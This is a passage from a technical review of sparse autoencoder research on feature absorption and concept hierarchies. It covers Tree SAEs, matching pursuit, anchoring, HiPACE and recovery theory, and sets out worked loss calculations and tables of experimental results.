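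They also require the parent's and child's columns to both point towards the child's concept. They train a probe to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and take the probe's direction as the concept's. The score is the smaller of the two columns' cosine similarities with that direction. If the direction is (f + g)/√2 and the two latents write f and g, both similarities are 0.71. If the parent writes something unrelated, its similarity is about 0, and so is the score. The "Republican" latent fails because the time latent's column contributes almost nothing to its concept.

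This condition isn't sufficient alone either. For a latent that fires on "Monday", a latent for number prefixes such as "mon" and "poly" matched the probe slightly better than the time latent did. Only coverage rules out the prefix latent, because it doesn't fire on all the child's cases. Cao and colleagues therefore require both conditions.

Absorption can happen between two features that are unrelated in meaning, because the saving in active latents depends on how often they occur together. A test of coverage can therefore find pairs at risk of absorption, even though it can't show that one concept is a more specific version of the other.

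The Tree SAE places latents in two or four layers, assigns each latent a parent in an earlier layer or none, and sets a child's activation to zero when its parent is inactive. Its loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, much as Matryoshka training does. During training, it moves children that have stopped firing to parents with a large accumulated error. Meaning plays no part in these moves, so a child can be assigned to an unrelated parent. That parent then has to fire at least weakly whenever the child is needed, which could produce pairs like the one with "Republican".

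Cao and colleagues argue that the layered loss pulls the parent's column towards the child's concept and so satisfies their second condition. In their calculation for a single child concept, the loss is about 2 − 2P² − C² when the two columns are perpendicular, where P and C are the similarities of the parent's and child's columns to the concept. The loss is 0.5 if both similarities are 0.71, and 0 if the parent's column matches the concept exactly and the child's contributes nothing. The calculation leaves out the parent's other cases, which are all that keep the parent's column from moving fully to the child's concept. The same pull causes hedging in Matryoshka dictionaries.

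The comparison covered Tree, Matryoshka and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 24,576 latents with 32 to 80 active. The Tree SAE had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka, and less than TopK. Its composition was slightly higher than Matryoshka's, and its reconstruction was better than that of either. The Tree SAE also contained many more pairs that met both conditions. But GPT-2 small is far too small for the first-letter test to be reliable, so the absorption scores deserve little weight.

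A gate also requires a hierarchy without exceptions. If a child occurs without its parent 5% of the time, then in those cases either the child's latent must stay silent or the parent's latent must fire even though its concept is absent. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rigid tree leaves many latents unused and still contains pairs that fail the second condition, and they suggest a softer gate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* drew up requirements from research on taxonomies and found that current dictionaries for visual data usually contain the material for sensible hierarchies, but arranging it into a good one remains difficult.

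### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all latents at once from the original activation. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Find the column with the largest inner product with the residual.
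3. Activate that latent at the strength of the inner product, and subtract its contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until the error is small enough.

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the column just chosen, so the next column has to explain something else. Costa and colleagues designed the method for what they call conditional orthogonality, in which concepts at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular but those at the same level may overlap. For example, the direction for "dog" would be perpendicular to the direction for whatever distinguishes a corgi, while the directions for corgis and greyhounds could be close. Earlier work had found roughly this arrangement in language models, and a general penalty on overlap would distort it.

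The test used 20 known features, made up of 11 parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the parent and child levels separate but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true features didn't have. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the sibling overlaps when those overlaps were moderate, but began to lose both when the overlaps were large.

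On four vision models, it also explained more variance than the other designs at the same number of active latents. Its dictionary columns overlapped more overall, but the ones it chose for any one input overlapped less. Because each step can only lower the error, users can change the number of active latents after training, whereas a TopK autoencoder may get worse when used with a different number than it was trained with.

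None of this removes the advantage of a fused column. If the activation is f + g and the dictionary has the clean columns f and g, matching pursuit needs two steps. If the columns are instead f and (f + g)/√2, the second has the larger inner product with the activation (1.41 against 1), so matching pursuit picks it first and one step leaves no error. This lowers the loss only when there are too few steps to cover every feature present. Training then favours the absorbed dictionary, as it does with a tight BatchTopK budget.

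This may be why Cao and colleagues got a much less favourable result on GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of their four designs but more absorption, splitting and composition than plain TopK. The designs didn't have quite the same number of active latents, because Cao and colleagues fixed only the maximum for matching pursuit, and the model's size again makes the absorption scores doubtful. But the composition result doesn't depend on spelling, and it agrees with the high overlap that Costa and colleagues themselves found.

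Greedy selection also causes errors when overlapping features are present together. If two siblings have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and are both present at strength 1, the first step activates one of them at 1.5, because its inner product with the input includes part of the other. The second step activates the other at only 0.75, leaving a squared error of 0.19. An encoder that solved for both at once would recover their strengths exactly. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the method may suit flat or entangled features poorly, and present it as a way to study one kind of structure rather than as a better autoencoder in general.

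### Choosing latents by their effect on the model

These objectives depend only on activations. Martin-Linares and Ling also use the language model's predictions. After training a Matryoshka autoencoder, they multiply each early latent's activation by the gradient of the language model's next-token loss along that latent's column, which estimates how much the latent affects the prediction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect, freeze those latents' encoder directions and retrain everything else. They repeat this for seven rounds, and the core consists of the 197 latents selected in both of the last two.

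In the main version, the core latents don't count towards the limit on active latents. Turning off a general core latent when a specific one fires therefore frees no room for other latents, which removes the usual reason for absorption. The resulting dictionaries improved several SAEBench scores for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. But up to 197 latents can be active beyond the stated number, and absorption tends to fall as more latents are active, so a fair comparison has to use the version in which core latents count towards the limit.

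This selection assumes that the concepts worth keeping are those with a large effect on the next word. Whether "starts with S" enters the core therefore depends on the text used to measure its effect. It is a poor candidate on ordinary text, but it determines the answer in Chanin and colleagues' spelling prompts.

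## 2025 to 2026: whether the sparsest and the most concept-aligned dictionary can coincide

These methods leave open whether a sparse objective can have the concept-aligned dictionary as its best solution. Mathematicians had proved that it can for several kinds of data before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model, but the proofs depend on strict conditions that language probably violates.

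### Conditions for recovery

Suppose we already know the feature directions and want only the strengths. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states a theorem for this case from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most s features are active, the code with the smallest L1 norm that reproduces the activation is the correct one, provided that for any combination of up to 2s features, the squared length of the resulting vector is within 71% of the sum of the squared strengths. The condition covers 2s features because two codes with s active features each can differ in up to 2s places. If such a difference produced a zero vector, both codes would give the same activation, and we couldn't tell them apart.

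Random directions very probably pass the test once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times s log(m/s), where m is the number of features. For s = 50 active features out of a million, s log(m/s) is only about 495. The theorem applies to each activation separately, so it doesn't matter which features tend to occur together. If we have the right directions, we can find the right strengths even for a parent and its child.

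Finding the directions is harder. According to Levine, classical results show that the dictionary is determined, up to the order and scale of its columns, when the codes are exactly sparse and the sets of features that occur together are varied enough. A little noise then causes only small errors. Variety is needed because if red things were always triangles and triangles always red, with fixed strengths, the activations would contain only the sum of the two directions, and no method could separate them.

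Cui and colleagues (2025) studied the question for sparse autoencoders in *On the theoretical understanding of identifiable sparse autoencoders and beyond*. Tang and colleagues describe Cui's result as a set of necessary conditions for autoencoders with tied weights. Their own theory also covers untied weights and shows that the true directions give nearly zero reconstruction error if there is at least one latent per feature, the directions overlap little, and features are rare enough that two seldom occur together.

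Levine points out that the features of real networks occur together, which violates the classical conditions. He therefore lists as an open problem when every best solution recovers the true directions and when it merges some of them, given how much the directions overlap, how sparse the features are and how they correlate.

### A spare latent is enough to favour fusion

The classical guarantees apply to a dictionary with one column per feature. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and an extra column can change the best solution even when all features are independent.

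If two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur independently in 10% of samples, exactly one is present in 18% of samples and both are present in 1%. With one latent for each feature, the expected L0 and L1 are both 0.18 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.20. Adding a third latent for the pair lowers the expected L0 to 0.19 and the expected L1 by about 3%, to 0.18 + 1.41 × 0.01 = 0.194. The reconstruction stays perfect because an encoder can turn off both single latents when the pair occurs, as a commenter on Till's post had shown.

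More generally, if two features are equally common and each is present in a fraction q of the other's cases, the pair latent reduces their L1 penalty by a fraction of about 0.29q. For independent features, q is their frequency, so the reduction is tiny when they are rare. If each is present in half of the other's cases, the reduction is about 15%.

The extra column also breaks the condition for recovering the strengths. If the pair's direction is h = (f + g)/√2, then f + g − √2h = 0, so a combination of three columns has length zero. The code with the smallest L1 norm for f + g now uses only the pair latent. So independence isn't enough for the sparsest dictionary to match the features. The dictionary must also have no spare columns for fused latents, or the objective must penalize those latents, as counting bits does when the features are independent.

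### The best dictionary for a parent and child

For two nested features, a parent and a child, the best dictionary includes a fused column even when it has no column to spare. One column is the parent's direction, and the other is the direction of parent and child together. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports that a proof of this appears in a research agenda from MAIS (Math for AI Safety), a project that collects agendas and open problems and includes Levine's survey.

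This result is stronger than Chanin and colleagues' proof, which compared only the dictionaries along one path. The result assumes exact coding, meaning every activation gets the best possible code for the dictionary, even if a simple encoder could not compute it. The loss is half the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm of the code.

When both features have strength 1, the straight-line argument for perfect reconstruction also gives this answer when the code may contain some error. If unit-length columns have activations that add up to t, the reconstruction can't be longer than t, so the loss for an input x is at least

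½(‖x‖ − t)² + λt

which is smallest at t = ‖x‖ − λ. A dictionary can reach this minimum only if it has a column that points exactly along x. A parent and child produce only two inputs other than zero, f and f + g. With two columns, the dictionary can have one for each, and no other pair of columns does as well on both. This holds however rare the child is, and for any λ below 1.

When feature strengths vary, the second column changes, but L1 still favors mixing some of the parent into it. Suppose the parent's strength a and the child's strength b each vary between 1 and 2. The second column can then contain up to half as much of the parent as of the child and still allow perfect reconstruction. At that maximum, a sample with both features has an L1 penalty of about a + 0.62b, compared with a + b for the clean dictionary. The average penalty for these samples falls from 3 to about 2.43.

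The argument for fixed strengths also applies to larger sets of features. If a dictionary has as many columns as there are distinct inputs, the best one gives each input its own column. L1 favours the true features only if the dictionary is too narrow to list their combinations and the features combine in too many ways for a few fused columns to cover.

### When several children collapse into one parent

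In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues study a different case, in which several children of one parent are active at once. Each child has the direction v + αr, where v is the parent's direction, r is specific to the child and perpendicular to every other direction, and α sets how distinct the children are. If k children are active, the activation contains kv plus α times each active child's r.

They compare two ways to code this under an L0 penalty. A latent for each child reconstructs the activation perfectly and costs λk. A single latent for the parent costs λ but loses the specific parts, which adds α²k to the squared error. The parent latent is at least as good when

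λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.5 and k = 3, the threshold is 0.75, where both strategies have a loss of 2.25. The formula doesn't apply to k = 1, where the child's own latent always has the lower loss.

The paper calls the collapse into one parent latent "absorption", but the strategy with one latent per child is closer to Chanin and colleagues' meaning, because each child's column contains the parent's direction and no separate parent latent needs to fire. A dictionary with one latent for v and one for each r would keep the general and specific parts apart, but it always uses one more latent than having only the child latents.

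The table adds this dictionary and a fused one to the comparison, again for α² = 0.5 and k = 3:

| Dictionary | Active latents | Squared error | Loss at λ = 0.25 | Loss at λ = 0.75 | Loss at λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and specific parts | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| One latent per child | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Parent alone | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| One latent per set of three children | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

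If the dictionary is wide enough, the fused latents in the last row have the lowest loss at every penalty, and separate latents for the general and specific parts never do. The threshold therefore only compares two strategies and doesn't identify the best dictionary.

*HiPACE* reports that the threshold predicted the transition to within 5.3% in all 30 synthetic settings. But this check compared the same two strategies on sampled data, so it mainly confirms that the most common number of active children summarizes the whole distribution well. In a more informative test with trained TopK autoencoders, the transition came within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with 16 children, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside some specific ones.

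The researchers then looked for the effect in public autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model. They took families of words from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that apples and pears are kinds of fruit. Families with higher thresholds should be less likely to collapse, so the researchers preregistered the prediction that a smaller share of words in those families would have the same strongest latent. They required a correlation of −0.6 or below between threshold and share, and found +0.41. Much of this came from family size, since a large share of words is more likely to have the same strongest latent by chance in a small family.

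They then developed another measure, the gap between how well the dictionary matches a family's shared direction and how well it matches the members' directions. On 50 families, this gap's correlation with the threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They fixed the procedure and repeated it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. The effect did not appear in groups of unrelated words.

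The replication makes a chance result unlikely, but it doesn't establish that sparsity caused the pattern. The theorem depends on how many children are active at once, whereas the test used the total number of children in the family. The test also compared families within each dictionary, so the penalty didn't vary. Families whose members lie further apart have higher thresholds, but any dictionary that follows the activations might match such a family's shared direction less well than its members' directions, whatever the dictionary's penalty.

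*HiPACE* also tries to rule out hedging. It describes hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, and reports a median cosine similarity of 0.94 between the two. But Chanin and colleagues, who defined hedging, found that the latent acquires part of the other feature in both its encoder and its decoder. We would therefore expect hedging to produce close agreement, so the control doesn't exclude it. A mismatch would point to absorption of the "short" kind.

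Adding a family's shared direction to Pythia's activations raised the model's score for the parent word by a median of 0.052, while random directions had almost no effect. But adding a child's direction raised the score by the same amount. So the intervention shows that the model uses the family's directions, but not that it has a separate direction for the parent.

### Perfect reconstruction without the features

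Tang and colleagues study what reconstruction alone can determine, with no explicit sparsity penalty and only the activation function limiting which latents fire. They show that when there are more latents than features, many dictionaries can reach zero reconstruction error, including some that contain none of the true feature directions.

Take four ReLU latents in a plane that point right, left, up and down. One horizontal and one vertical latent can reconstruct any point perfectly, and the same is true if we rotate all four by the same angle. In a space with n dimensions, n pairs of opposite latents can reconstruct every activation perfectly, whatever the features are. All these dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so training has to rely on sparsity to select the right one.

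To study training, they replace the full loss with an approximation that considers each feature on its own:

loss ≈ Σ M_d ‖w_d − Dσ(Ew_d)‖²

Here w_d is the direction of feature d, and M_d depends on how often d is the only feature present. The approximation is good if features are so rare that two almost never occur together. The theorem allows each feature to be present in up to 1/n of samples, where n is the number of features. But at that limit, its bound on the approximation error is as large as the largest possible reconstruction error, so the bound is useful only when features are much rarer.

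A child feature never occurs without its parent, so it is never the only feature present. Its M_d is zero, and it drops out of the approximate loss. The proof also assumes that features are independent, which makes joint occurrences far rarer than single ones. In Chanin and colleagues' toy data, parent and child would have occurred together in 1.25% of samples if they were independent, but they occurred together in 5%. The approximation therefore can't describe the hierarchy that causes absorption in that data.

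Tang and colleagues' theorem about absorption avoids the problem by defining the parent differently. In their definition, "dog" is a group of breeds with no direction of its own, and each breed can occur alone. They show that if one latent can respond to all the breeds, it is also possible for that latent to miss one breed and a separate latent to cover it. The proof raises the first latent's threshold until the breed that activates it least no longer does. Exceptions could plausibly arise this way, but the theorem concerns how a dictionary divides up similar directions and doesn't cover a child's latent that takes over the direction of a parent feature.

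Training also does not necessarily get stuck in such arrangements, because changing the encoder and decoder together might lower the loss even at a partial minimum.

### Anchoring some latents to known features

Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring as a remedy. A penalty ties some latents' encoder rows and decoder columns to a few known feature directions, in the hope of guiding the other latents too. They tested it on synthetic data with 1,000 independent features in 768 dimensions, using 16,000 latents, and on image representations from CLIP, where the average representation of each of 1,000 classes stood in for a true feature. They count a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it.

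| Data | Autoencoder | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring | Average similarity | Average similarity with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| Synthetic | JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| Synthetic | TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| Synthetic | BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Synthetic | Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982 | 0.985 |
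| CLIP | TopK | 0% | 24.1% | 0.517 | 0.851 |
| CLIP | BatchTopK | 0% | 24.1% | 0.508 | 0.847 |
| CLIP | Matryoshka | 0% | 24.5% | 0.683 | 0.858 |

The scores for the synthetic data exclude the anchored features, so anchoring did help find other features, but only a few. The choice of sparsity mattered more. A TopK autoencoder without anchors recovered every feature with 32 active latents, 94% with 64 and 87% with 128. The best setting was the one closest to the true average of ten active features.

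The gains on CLIP look much larger but are harder to interpret. The researchers didn't subtract the average of all images before computing the class averages, so the class averages may share a large common component. Anchoring 30 latents to some class averages could then bring the dictionary closer to all the others without separating the classes better.

These tests also can't show whether anchoring prevents absorption or fusion. The synthetic features are independent, so none is a child of another. The score counts only the best match to each feature, so a dictionary with 1,000 correct latents and 15,000 fused ones would score perfectly. The data are also outside the theory's range, because each feature is present in 1% of samples, ten times the theorem's limit, and only about 0.04% of samples contain exactly one feature.

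### 3,500 fits without a full recovery

If the best dictionary for a parent and child feature is the fused one, we might expect trained autoencoders to merge nested features and recover the rest. The MAIS project proposed an experiment to map the boundary between these two outcomes, and Plascencia carried out part of it.

The experiment trains basic ReLU autoencoders on data with 256 features, which have random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature is present in one sample out of 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. The features form 128 pairs, and the experiment varies the share γ of pairs in which one feature is the child of the other. It also varies the L1 weight λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 and the number of latents from 128 to 512. This gives 165 settings, each with 20 random starts.

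Recovery requires every one of the 256 features to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A merge requires a latent that is almost exactly a mixture of two features and has a similarity of at most 0.9 with each. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders by the exact protocol, covering ten settings, and found no full recovery and no merge. These are six of the ten settings:

| γ | λ | Latents | Features matched | Median best similarity | Average active latents | Average true features present |
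|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 123 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0% | 0.47 | 80 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 115 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 122 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.47 | 115 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 120 | 6.1 |

Reconstruction was nearly perfect in every setting, but the codes were 10 to 28 times too dense. The factor of 10, for 512 latents, compares the share of latents active with the share of features present; comparing the counts instead gives about 20. The learned directions were far from the features, though closer than random directions would be, since the best match among 256 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.34. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase.

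Doubling the length of training at one of the settings barely changed the result. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more autoencoders across all 165 settings, using the usual small random batches instead of the whole data set at every step. Again there was no full recovery and no merge. A third of these autoencoders had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features, but the other 2,200 had enough. Nesting made almost no difference. The highest average share of matched features was 4.6% with no nested pairs and 4.5% when every pair was nested.

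### Why the trained dictionaries differ from the optimum

The proof for two nested features assumes the best possible code for each activation, but a sparse autoencoder must compute its code with one simple encoder. Plascencia lists this as one possible reason for the gap, along with the larger number of features, the finite data and the path training takes. A rough calculation suggests that the encoder accounts for a large part of the gap.

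Suppose the dictionary contains the 256 true directions, no features are nested, and each encoder row points along its feature. On average, eight features are present, and their overlaps disturb each reading by about 0.54, which is large relative to feature strengths of 1 to 2. Even if only the right latents fire, the disturbance produces a reconstruction loss of about 1.2. At the largest λ, the L1 penalty adds 0.12, for a total of about 1.3.

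The dictionary of 64 opposite pairs does much better. It reconstructs every activation perfectly with an average L1 of about 27, so its total loss at the same λ is about 0.27. It also has 64 active latents at a time, fairly close to the 80 to 123 in the experiment. A trained encoder could reduce the interference somewhat, but probably not enough to close this gap, especially at smaller λ. So the diffuse solutions may have a lower loss than the true dictionary, in which case longer training wouldn't help, but a much stronger penalty might.

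This would also explain why TopK did much better than ReLU in Tang and colleagues' test. Opposite pairs need one active latent per dimension, or 768 in those data, and TopK's budget of 32 or 128 active latents rules them out. The ReLU autoencoder's average similarity was 0.205, little better than the score of about 0.15 expected from random directions. Too little sparsity pressure can therefore also prevent a dictionary from matching the features, even when reconstruction looks excellent.

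The experiment is a weak test of absorption. Making a feature a child also makes it 32 times rarer, so it occurs in only one sample in 1,024. By the earlier calculation for varying strengths, absorbing every child in the fully nested data would lower the total L1 of a clean dictionary by only about 1%. In Chanin and colleagues' toy data, full absorption lowered the combined L1 of the parent and child by about 10%. The definition of a merge is also narrow. For perpendicular features with these strengths, the absorbing column that still allows perfect reconstruction has a similarity of 0.89 with the child, which is barely low enough to count as a merge, and a partly absorbed parent would not count.

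Plascencia used a single set of random directions and one autoencoder design, so the results may not extend to others. Conjecture's L1 autoencoders had recovered almost all the features in toy data with two features per dimension, while Plascencia's data had four. But crowding alone can't explain the result, because Matryoshka autoencoders still had a high average F1 on *SynthSAEBench*, which has about 21 features per dimension. That benchmark scores each latent against its best match and doesn't require a latent for every feature, so a dictionary can do well on it and still fail Plascencia's test. The number of features present at once, the sparsity method and the strictness of the test all affect whether a dictionary counts as aligned.

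### Concepts as sets of examples

All these results assume that the data have a true list of features. Zhang and colleagues, a different group, drop this assumption in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as the set of examples to which it applies. A latent also defines a set, the examples on which it fires, so learning a concept means making the two sets match.

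A ReLU latent can match a concept only if one flat boundary separates its examples from the rest, and convex hulls show when such a boundary exists. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. The boundary exists if and only if the convex hull of the concept's examples doesn't meet the convex hull of all the other examples. (For infinite sets, the second hull includes its boundary.)

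Consider a parent and child with fixed strengths. The possible activations are 0 for neither, f for the parent alone and f + g for both:

| Concept | Examples | Other examples | Can one latent separate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | f, f + g | 0 | Yes |
| Child | f + g | 0, f | Yes |
| Parent without the child | f | 0, f + g | Yes |

The third concept, the set on which an absorbed parent latent fires, passes because f doesn't lie on the line between 0 and f + g. Geometry alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the clean parent latent to the one with exceptions.

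Other concepts fail the test, such as "exactly one of the two" for a pair of unrelated features that can occur separately or together. Its examples are f and g, and its non-examples are 0 and f + g. The line segment from f to g crosses the one from 0 to f + g at their midpoints, so no single latent can separate the examples from the non-examples, for the same reason that one neuron couldn't pick out Olah's black circles and white triangles. Two latents can separate them if we count only the inputs on which both fire. In general, a group of latents can separate a concept this way if no non-example lies within the convex hull of the concept's examples.

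This helps in practice with concepts that lie between others. In a synthetic test with one concept surrounded by its neighbours, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.41, while the overlap of seven latents reached 0.89. Each of the seven fired on several concepts, so only their combination was selective. The theorem shows that suitable latents can exist but does not guarantee that training will find them.

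Whether a latent is impure depends on the concepts we compare it with, since the set of inputs it fires on is itself a concept. A latent that fires on tigers and cars looks polysemantic because English has separate words for them but no single word covering both.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such mismatches in 36 SAEBench autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they considered the latents that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and chose the one that fired least often overall. In only 5% of cases did the tokens it fired on closely match the tokens starting with the letter. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests a concept more like "b near the start". But the 70% rule favours broad latents because it excludes those with high precision and low recall, which are common in the sparsest dictionaries. The 5% figure therefore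 probably overstates the mismatch.

They also re-examined absorption in one TopK dictionary with about 4,000 latents. The latent for "s" missed 682 tokens, and on 306 of them a latent for "st" fired instead. The "st" latent also fired on "estanding", a fragment that doesn't start with s. Across the dictionaries, almost none of the latents that took over a letter's cases fired only where the letter's latent also fired, and on average half of their tokens started with other letters. They conclude that absorption can occur between two overlapping concepts of the model as well as between a parent concept and its child.

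The "s" latent had a positive encoder score on most of the tokens it missed, but other latents scored higher and filled the limited number of active slots. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, by contrast, the hole in the encoder would have kept the parent's latent from firing even without competition from other latents. Allowing more latents to be active should help more directly when a latent is only outscored. In these dictionaries, as the number of active latents increased, the chance that a parent's latent fires when the child's does rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. But at the highest levels, the parent's latent also fired on many unrelated tokens.

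Defining concepts as sets of examples makes these mismatches measurable, but it ignores the direction a latent adds to the reconstruction. Two latents can fire on the same examples and add different directions, as a clean and an absorbing latent for "short" would. The definition also doesn't identify which sets matter to the network, since every latent perfectly matches the set of examples it fires on. Identifying the sets that matter requires evidence about what later layers use, such as the ablations for "short".
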